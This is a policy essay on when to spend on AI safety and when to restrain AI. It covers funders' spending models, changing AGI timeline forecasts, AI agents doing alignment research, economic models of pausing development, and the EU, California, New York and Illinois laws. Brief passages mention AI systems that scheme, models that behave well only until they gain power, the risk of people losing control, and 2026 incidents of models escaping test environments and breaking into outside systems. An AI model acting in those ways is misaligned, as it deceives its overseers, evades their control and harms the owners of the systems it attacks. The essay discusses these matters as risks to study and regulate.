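Funders were then spending at most 3% a year. Cook and Corlouer concluded that they should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. If AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, the best schedule raises the chance of success by a relative 39% (such as from 20% to 28%) compared with spending 4% every year. If AGI is likely only by 2050 and safety is hard, the gain is less than 2%.

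The exact rates depend heavily on guesses. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook reports spending at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Cook later ran it with a wide range of values for nearly every input. In those runs, the best constant rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are more believable than 35%, but still above what funders spent.

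The model also assumes that the funder has no use for money left over once AGI arrives. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model in which leftover money is still useful. The best spending rate in that model peaks at 3% a year if AGI is likely by about 2050, and at 5% if it is likely within ten years. An earlier draft that treated leftover money as worthless favoured much faster spending.

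In Cook and Corlouer's model, a late warning raises the measure of success by 36% and favors faster early spending rather than saving. One likely reason is their assumption that last-minute work goes better for a funder that has already built up research and influence.

The second version of the model gives less support to fast spending. In it, the funder either builds capacity, such as skills and trust, or uses it up on immediate work. The funder should use up no more than about 3% of capacity a year if AGI is likely by 2040 or 2050, and 5–10% if it is likely by 2030. The two versions are compatible, because training a researcher uses up money but builds capacity. Together they suggest that much of the early money should go to people.

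Money saved for later can also be lost. Cook and Corlouer's starting sum of $4 billion was part of a rough total of $32 billion. More than half of that total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed the following month. The risk of such losses is a reason to spend sooner, though in the model a funder with less money should spend a smaller share of it each year.

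### Timelines that keep moving

*AI timelines* are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, calculated how much more accurate timelines would improve a funder's chance of success, using a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. A funder that is almost certain of the medium timeline improves its chance by 40% if it becomes convinced of the short one and changes its spending to match. The opposite correction improves the chance by 20%.

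These figures are unreliable. One of Cook's worked examples gives 35% instead of 40%. Cook also writes that the largest gains go to people who are wrongly sure of short timelines, which doesn't fit the summary. A more useful result is that small changes in confidence hardly matter. For example, a funder whose confidence in the short timeline rises from 40% to 60% has little reason to change its plans.

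Funders can therefore ignore many forecast revisions, which have been frequent. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The table gives the date by which each of them thought there was a 50% chance of AGI. The last row comes from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the others from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026).

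| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Some of these changes had little to do with news about AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the forecasters had improved their model of how AI speeds up AI research. In April 2026, the dates moved earlier because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that their timelines had barely changed.

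They changed a great deal three months later, mostly because of one report. METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

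In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this report to calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given that less than a 4% chance by November. Unless somebody deliberately slows development, they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

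Other forecasters moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Recent forecasts have also erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that almost everyone, including forecasters with strong track records, underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

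In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord advises people to plan for a wide range of dates instead of assuming that advanced AI will arrive early or late. His median date for AI that could take over the world and that doubles the speed of scientific progress is 2038, and his 80% range is 3 to 100 years away. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026), he kept the median but said he couldn't rule out such AI arriving in nine months. He wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, and safety specialists to do more work that takes five years or longer to produce benefits. Different people can specialise in different dates, as long as they don't all choose the same one.

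Ord uses a book as an example of slow work. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and in March he put the chance that transformative AI would arrive first at 20%, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If METR's findings raised that chance to 60%, the book would keep only 40%, but it would still be a better choice than a quick project if it could do three times as much good.

The spending rates in Cook and Corlouer's table depend on how many years are left, so funders can roughly update them. The top two rows use medians of 2030 and 2040, which were eight and eighteen years away in 2022. Ord's date of 2038 is now twelve years away, which falls between those rows and implies spending 12–30% a year if the problem is of medium difficulty. The AI Futures Project's dates would imply spending even faster than the top row's rate. A funder who accepts the model should therefore spend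 well over 3% a year on either view. Finding enough good projects may be harder, since Cook and Corlouer thought that funders already lacked them in 2022.

### Which safety work keeps its value

How long safety research stays useful depends on what AI companies build next, whereas an N95 mask lasts about five years regardless. Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1–30% of the research done on language models in 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. This implies that its value halves every 4 to 16 years, so about 37–77% would still be useful if AGI came in 2028. If timelines are short, researchers can already study systems much like the ones they worry about, which weakens Ord's main reason for delay.

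Trained people usually stay useful for longer than particular findings, because they can move to new problems when AI systems change. Ord recalls that ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But people need salaries and useful work in the meantime, and they take years to train. A student who starts a four-year doctorate in 2027 will finish in 2031, which may be too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are right.

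Tools for measuring AI progress can go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project based its 2025 model largely on METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI model can complete about half the time. Within months METR had issued a new version of the measure. By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought the method had "huge weaknesses" for predicting when AI would automate coding, and they preferred to measure how much AI speeds up engineers. A team that knows how to build such tests is more valuable than any single test, because it can move to new questions. METR's staff, for example, could turn to studying Anthropic's research when a new question became urgent.

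Ord counted political influence among the lasting resources that people should build early, while Cook and Corlouer assumed in their 2022 model that half of it disappears in under three years. Both can be right about different kinds of influence. Personal contacts at one AI company lose their value if a rival takes the lead, but an agency with the legal power to inspect any developer keeps its influence whichever company leads. The agency does need a yearly budget, which a government may cut after several quiet years, as with pandemic stockpiles.

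### Waiting for AI to do the research

A newer argument for waiting is that AI will soon do safety research faster and more cheaply than people. Early results support it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, and the agents did better than human researchers.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended this to ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks without making the model much less capable. Their best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times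 larger.

In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Their methods did worse than the best ones developed by AI agents. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the safety gap and the people closed 20%. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. People might have come closer with a few months, since eight hours is a short time to invent and test a training method, but they would also have cost far more.

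The agents could do this work because other researchers had already built benchmarks for the ten failures. Good measurements and automated research make each other more useful. But nobody has a reliable benchmark for some of the most serious worries, such as a model that behaves well only until it has the power to do otherwise.

AI models may also be poor at judging which research is worth doing, though the evidence here is one philosopher's impressions from July rather than measurements. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord was impressed that an AI had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture, but said it wasn't clear that AI could work out which questions are interesting. He also expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation with a leading model, and others that a non-specialist would miss. He thinks models produce answers that users will find convincing, so a weak research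 proposal from an AI might look better than it is.

A funder who leaves research to AI therefore still needs people who can tell good work from bad. *Can we safely automate alignment research* treats judging the work as a central problem. It becomes harder if the AI might be scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims. The essay proposes that automated researchers do much of the work of testing and improving the methods people use to check AI.

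Cheap safety research may also become available only shortly before the danger arrives, because the same agents can speed up the work that makes AI more powerful. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this speedup has already begun. Cook and Corlouer expected money to be almost useless for research after a late warning, and assumed that doubling it would speed up research by less than 4%. That guess now looks too pessimistic, since money could buy computing time for large numbers of automated researchers. Funders therefore have a better reason than they did in 2022 to keep some money back.

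Funders don't have a good reason to hold back all their money until AI makes research cheaper. Suppose a funder has $1 million for experiments that AI will do for a tenth of the price in two years, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the danger arrives first. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, ten times as many experiments are worth only twice as much. If spending everything now is worth 1, waiting is worth 1.4 on average, but spending half now and half later is worth about 1.9. Spending the first half-million now achieves four-fifths of what spending the whole million now would, even if the danger comes early. The best use for that first half is work that AI can't yet do well, such as designing benchmarks for failures that nobody can measure and training people to judge proposals.

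## Economic models of when to restrain a risky technology

A donor who funds safety research too early loses only money, but a government that holds back AI too early also gives up whatever benefits AI would have brought in the meantime. The government therefore needs a stronger reason to act before the danger is clear. Economists have built several models of this choice since 2023, and their conclusions differ largely because they assume different things about how people find out whether a technology is dangerous.

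### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a disastrous flaw. If it does, the flaw appears at an unknown date and harms every sector using the technology each year from then on. Some sectors can switch back, but others cannot. Schools, for instance, might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that they harm students' learning.

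If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]

Q_N and Q_O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, so the left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ is the probability that the flaw exists, λ is the chance per year that it appears if it exists, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the total loss to a stuck sector from then on, which is the old output it could have had plus the harm from the new technology (δ per unit of new output), minus the output the new technology still produces. ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies.

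Suppose the new technology produces 1.2 a year and the old one 1, and the flaw would do harm of 2.4 a year. The new technology grows by 2% a year and the old one by 1%, and the discount rate is 5%. A sector stuck with the new technology loses 65 in total, so a sector should switch to it only if the chance of getting stuck is below 0.2/65, or about 0.3% a year. If the new technology grew by 4% a year, the loss would be 145 and the highest acceptable chance would fall to about 0.14%. Faster progress can therefore be a reason for more caution, because the harm grows along with the technology's power. Faster progress may still favour quicker adoption in the first years, because it widens the new technology's advantage.

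Each year without a disaster lowers μ, just as ten dry years reassured the second panel of engineers in the flood example. The best plan is to start in the sectors where the flaw would do least harm, adopting slowly at first and faster later. Companies that bear only part of the harm will adopt too fast. A government can correct this with a separate tax for each sector or, failing that, ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

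This plan works because people in the model learn about the flaw equally fast no matter how little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. The flaw also appears at the same rate whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do, so restraint limits the damage but doesn't make a disaster less likely. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new one as soon as it became more productive.

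### Learning by use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people can discover whether AI is harmful only by using it. The model has two periods. In each, AI brings a benefit b and, with probability μ, a harm d that is larger than b. A regulator decides how widely to allow AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period equals the share of the economy that uses it.

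If the regulator can withdraw AI after discovering harm, it should allow full use at once when

μ < (1 + β)b / (d + βb)

where β is the weight it gives to the second period. (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs give a plus.) Suppose b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9. A regulator that expected to learn nothing would allow AI only if the probability of harm was below 25%. One that learns from use should allow it up to 39%, accepting a likely loss in the first period in return for knowing what to do in the second.

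If nobody can withdraw AI once people have adopted it, the regulator should instead allow full use only when μ is at most b / [(1 + β)d − βb], which is 15% in this example. If μ is between 15% and about 28%, the regulator should allow partial use and extend it if no harm appears. At 25%, it should start by allowing use in half the economy.

Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. If the harm were a permanent loss of control over AI, discovering it through use would be useless. The model also overstates how much early use reveals about slow harms. If chatbots affected children's development, the effect might take ten years to show, and one year of full use would reveal very little. Even when harm becomes clear, a government may struggle to withdraw a product that millions of people rely on.

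Past cases support both views of learning. Laboratory tests largely settled the biologists' fears about gene splicing, but OpenAI learned much less about misuse by holding back GPT-2. Waiting therefore seems most useful for dangers that researchers can reproduce in a laboratory and least useful for those that depend on how the public behaves.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Some kinds of learning, such as beta testing, don't fit neatly into either model. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) studied beta testing, in which a developer tries out a product before its general release. Gans notes that such testing can reveal harm without anyone adopting the product, but Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, count it as learning by use.

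In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. It learns both from each expansion and from the passing of time. The regulator knows no more than the company, and often less. The company is more willing to take risks than the regulator, either because it keeps an unusually large share of the gains or because much of the harm falls on others.

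The regulator announces a cap for each period t. The company pays nothing if

ℓ_t ≤ L_t

where ℓ_t is its scale and L_t is the cap, and it faces a prohibitive penalty if it goes over. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. The cap then depends on the evidence. A city might allow 100 driverless taxis this year and 500 next year if there are few accidents, but stay at 100 if there are many.

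Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however willing it is to take risks. If the company has private evidence of danger, it may stay below the cap. Because the company is more willing to gamble than the public, any reason that leads it to slow down is also a good reason for the public to want a slower pace. If the company has no such evidence, or doesn't care, the cap holds it to the pace the regulator would have chosen. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other rule can both provide this guarantee and never give the regulator reason to replace it partway through.

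The result would fail for a company more cautious than the public, such as a vaccine maker afraid of lawsuits, because a cap can't make anyone go faster. The model also has only one company, so it leaves out foreign rivals that the cap doesn't bind. The proof shows what form the rule should take but not how high the cap should be, which the regulator has to work out by estimating the benefits and harms. If those estimates are badly wrong, the guarantee is worth little.

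A slower pace also gives people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a speed limit is still the best rule when the danger shrinks over time, but they take the rate at which it shrinks as given. For AI, that rate depends on how productive safety research is.

### What a regulator can promise about AI

A government that slows AI development may want to make two promises: that the risk of catastrophe will never exceed some monthly ceiling, and that development will never fall more than a certain number of months behind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when it can keep both without knowing how productive safety research is. (Li Gan and Joshua Gans are different economists.)

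Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI goes from automating coding to beating top experts at virtually everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it. The ceiling for the three leading companies together is about 5% a month. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up.

Without any safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling, so researchers must halve the risk almost six times. If a company used all its computers for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's central estimate of productivity, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay. If research is less than 57% as productive as the central estimate, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can keep both promises.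 In symbols, they require

a ≥ ln(h / c) / [s(T + D)]

where a is productivity relative to the central estimate, h is the final model's monthly hazard rate without safety research, and c is the ceiling. The fastest possible rate of learning is s, the normal development time is T, and the permitted delay is D. Here ln(h / c) is 4.05 and s is 0.236 a month, which gives 0.57.

Meeting this condition isn't enough, because the company also needs computers to develop the AI. Gan proposes spending the first 12 months entirely on safety research and then developing the AI at the normal speed. The company's computing power quadruples during that year, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Under this plan, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the central estimate. At exactly 69%, the plan cuts the risk of catastrophe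 from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can rule out any productivity below the central estimate, a plan with 7.5 months of initial research reduces that loss to 4.1%. If productivity is between 57% and 69% of the central estimate, nobody yet knows whether another plan would work.

The ceiling alone does not guarantee a low total risk. A risk of about 5% a month for 30 months could add up to 77%, slightly more than the risk at full speed. The low figure of 8% is due to the year of research, not the ceiling itself.

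### What a month of delay buys

Gan also calculates the value of pausing development for a month:

v = mA − w

A is the total risk still ahead, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the risk of running the current model for another month. Gan measures risk by adding up monthly hazard rates, so a 75% chance of catastrophe counts as 1.386. At the start, m is 0.086 and w is 0.002, so v is 0.117. A one-month pause would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. If the company also moved its development computers to safety research, the month would be worth more than twice as much.

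The value of a pause falls as AI improves, because the current model becomes more dangerous and less of the risk remains ahead. After about month 16 of the 18, an ordinary pause makes catastrophe more likely. If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and an extra month of exposure only adds risk. In that case, a permanent limit on computing power for development that extended the 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points.

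Early research is valuable in the model because what people learn from weak AI also protects them from strong AI. Gan also tests a case that favors later research, in which half of that knowledge is lost by the end and research becomes three times as productive. The best time to start a one-year pause then moves from the beginning to month 9. Starting in month 9 lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, only slightly more than the 45 points from starting immediately.

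Gan chose the central estimate of productivity to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation with about a year of delay would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, so the model can't be used to confirm that delay works. It also assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the monthly risk of catastrophe, which nobody can do at present. The formula for the minimum productivity is more useful than these numbers, since a regulator can apply it to other estimates.

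### Bostrom's case for moving fast and pausing late

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the risk of human extinction from AI a serious subject, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long delays are usually a mistake for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

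In the simplest version of the model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is about how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately would raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the risk would have to be below 33%.

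The next version lets safety improve while people wait. The best delay, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of catastrophe today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. A life expectancy of 40 years makes m₀ 0.025, and one of 1,400 years makes m₁ about 0.0007. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The bracket is then 1.07, its logarithm is 0.071, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or eight months.

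If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 18.6%. At that point, another year of safety work would save no more people than would die of ordinary causes during that year. About a fifth of the people now alive would die during the delay, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

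Bostrom then assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The risk falls by about 30% over the next four months or so, and then progress slows. If the risk is 20% today, developers should pause for about nine months after AGI arrives. If they could also choose how fast to build AGI, they should build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should also be shorter if the system keeps passing safety tests and longer if it keeps failing them.

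### Objections to Bostrom's argument

The eight-month delay depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the same formula would give a delay of almost 11 years. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens the delay. With a discount rate of 3% a year, Bostrom's best delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years.

Leaving out future generations matters even more. If the aim is to maximize humanity's chance of surviving, and other disasters have a 0.1% chance per year of ending it, then under the same method it is best to wait until the risk from AI falls to 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) likewise found that humanity as a whole might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept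 more.

In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality. Another replied that most people care far more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Bostrom answered that concern for existing people is only one part of a reasonable moral view. The paper also says that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

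In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom rejects that defence because policymakers may take the conclusions literally. He also thinks most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk. Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. The consent objection would hold even if every number in the model were right, since a patient can refuse surgery that would probably help.

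Stopping late may also be much harder than the model assumes. A company would have to pause just when the rewards of continuing were greatest. Bostrom thinks a pause is least risky when the leading company uses up its lead over its rivals, but admits that such leads last only a few months, which is shorter than many of the recommended pauses. A longer pause would need a government or an international agreement, and Bostrom lists many ways this could go wrong. Rivals might carry on in secret, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Computers and methods might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced dangerously fast once it ended.

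An early pause could also act as a false alarm and make people reject a later pause that they need. This is a good argument against pausing long before AI is dangerous, but it doesn't show that a late pause is feasible.

Bostrom and Gan also disagree about when AI is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, catastrophe can happen only at launch, so the only harm from keeping a finished system in the laboratory comes from the ordinary deaths and other dangers people face while they wait. In Gan's model, running a powerful system is dangerous even before launch, and AI advances from the midpoint to the top of its ability range in the last three months. A regulator that planned to pause near the end but misjudged the date by three months could miss its chance entirely. Forecasts of new technologies are usually wrong by years, so a plan that relies on a late pause needs a way to recognise when the time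 to pause has arrived.

### Which assumptions favour early, late or gradual restraint

| Assumption | Restraint it favours | Model |
|---|---|---|
| People learn about the danger as time passes, and adoption is hard to reverse | Early, then gradually relaxed | Acemoglu and Lensman |
| People learn mainly through use and can withdraw the technology | Late, once harm appears | Gans |
| People learn mainly through use but can't withdraw the technology | Gradual, starting with partial use | Gans |
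| People learn in both ways, and the company knows more than the regulator | Gradual, with a cap that depends on the evidence | Koh and Sanguanmoo |
| Safety research on weak AI also protects against strong AI | Early | Gan |
| Safety research works much better on strong AI, and earlier findings go out of date | Later, if people can still stop in time | Gan |
| Only people now alive count, and AI would greatly extend their lives | Late and usually brief | Bostrom |
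| Humanity's long-term survival counts most | Early or late, but much longer | Bostrom's formula with a different aim |

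## How early AI rules have fared

Real legislators change rules more slowly than the regulators in economists' models, who can tighten or loosen a rule whenever the evidence changes. By the time legislators have good evidence, the technology itself may be hard to change. David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology policy, described this problem in a 1980 book quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. While a technology is new, he argued, people could control it but don't know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

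More research can't fully remove early ignorance about a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology keeps changing, and that many of its effects appear only once people use it widely. Collingridge therefore recommended choices that are easy to correct. For example, a country can replace a bad design more easily if it relies on many small power stations rather than a few giant ones.

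AI policymakers face a version of this problem that the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the *evidence dilemma*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives the latest statement of it. AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

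Collingridge worried that the technology would become hard to change, and the evidence dilemma adds the worry that the rules will too. Both can happen with AI. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded. A law also gains defenders, such as the agency that enforces it and the companies that have paid to comply. The timing of an AI law therefore matters less if legislators can easily correct the law later.

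### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when most AI products did a single job. The proposal sorted uses of AI by how dangerous they were. It banned a few (such as social scoring by governments), set strict requirements for high-risk ones (such as screening job applicants), and left most others alone.

ChatGPT appeared 19 months later and did not fit this scheme, because the same model could write a poem, screen applicants or help a hacker. During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most powerful. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements start at different times. The current dates in the last three rows below come from EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026).

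| Part of the Act | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people they are talking to an AI, labelling deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Certain high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products that other EU laws regulate | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

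The high-risk deadlines came too soon because Europe's standards bodies did not finish on time the technical standards telling companies how to comply. The harms were already known. In 2021, employers were using software to screen applicants, and researchers knew that it could discriminate. As with California's electric-car quotas, lawmakers had fixed a date that depended on work others had not finished.

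Nobody has measured what the high-risk rules cost, because they do not yet apply. In 2021 the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and checking compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs are 5–9% of the system's value. The Commission wanted the law to pass, and its estimate doesn't count products that companies might decide not to build.

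The postponement also had a cost for companies that were ready for August 2026. They had paid for their preparations 16 months before they needed them, while competitors that gambled on a delay kept their money. The companies that had invested most in batteries suffered in a similar way when California cancelled its quotas.

Revising the Act has proved possible but slow. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due. Companies spent those eight months not knowing which deadline to plan for. The list of high-risk uses and the threshold that identifies the most powerful models are easier to change, because the Commission can update them without a new law.

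### California's veto and what followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that covered only models very expensive to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused severe harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, reports that he was concerned the bill was too broad and not properly based on risk. Newsom also objected that it selected models by size and cost, so it might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous.

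Wiener introduced another bill, SB 53, in 2025, this time focused on transparency. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it and similar bills in other states left out some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, such as liability for developers. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Center Forward (2026) explains that the law requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report serious incidents, and that it protects employees who raise concerns. The law is aimed at catastrophes, which it defines as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

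*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma. Under the law, companies choose how to manage their risks, but they have to disclose what they do, and the state can check their claims. The law costs little compared with stricter rules, and the information it produces should show whether those rules are necessary.

It is hard to tell how much evidence the law has produced. Ziosi and co-authors write that several hypothetical risks became documented ones in the year after it passed. For example, AI models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. But OpenAI published its own account of the best-known incident and might have done so without the law. Ziosi and co-authors also think California still has to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

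On 18 November 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, the state published recommendations for much stricter rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Under the recommendations, the state would set minimum safety standards, and companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

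SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, already included two of these proposals, outside checks and the ability to shut a model down. Its annual audits would have begun in 2026. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January 2027, according to Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), but an ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028. The veto may therefore have delayed California's audits by two years.

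It is uncertain whether those audits would have prevented any of the 2026 incidents. Few people knew how to audit an advanced AI model in 2024, and the first reports might have been mostly paperwork. California has since passed laws that set up a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, so an audit requirement adopted now would come after the state had decided who is qualified to do the audits. But a legal requirement in 2024 would have given people a reason to learn the job sooner, much as Germany's solar tariff gave manufacturers a reason to build larger factories.

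The veto also had a benefit, because the narrower law was easier for other states to copy.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires incident reports and creates a new oversight office. In July 2026 Illinois adopted SB 315, which requires AI companies to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, a requirement that California had dropped. No other American jurisdiction required such audits at the time, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The centre thinks the three states probably coordinated their laws.

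*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), compares the three. Although the think tank generally favours free markets, it considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A requirement to publish and follow a safety plan stays usable when the technology changes, since each company can rewrite its plan, while a requirement to run a particular test may be useless within a year.

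Even a transparency law has to define which companies it covers, and that definition can go out of date. In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado warns that too broad a definition of advanced models burdens fairly harmless ones. California's SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature still has to pass them.

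Opponents of state rules object mainly to the cost of complying with many different laws. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that a few large states are imposing expensive rules on the whole country, and they want Congress to override those rules. According to the GW centre, states had introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted 150 by July 2026.

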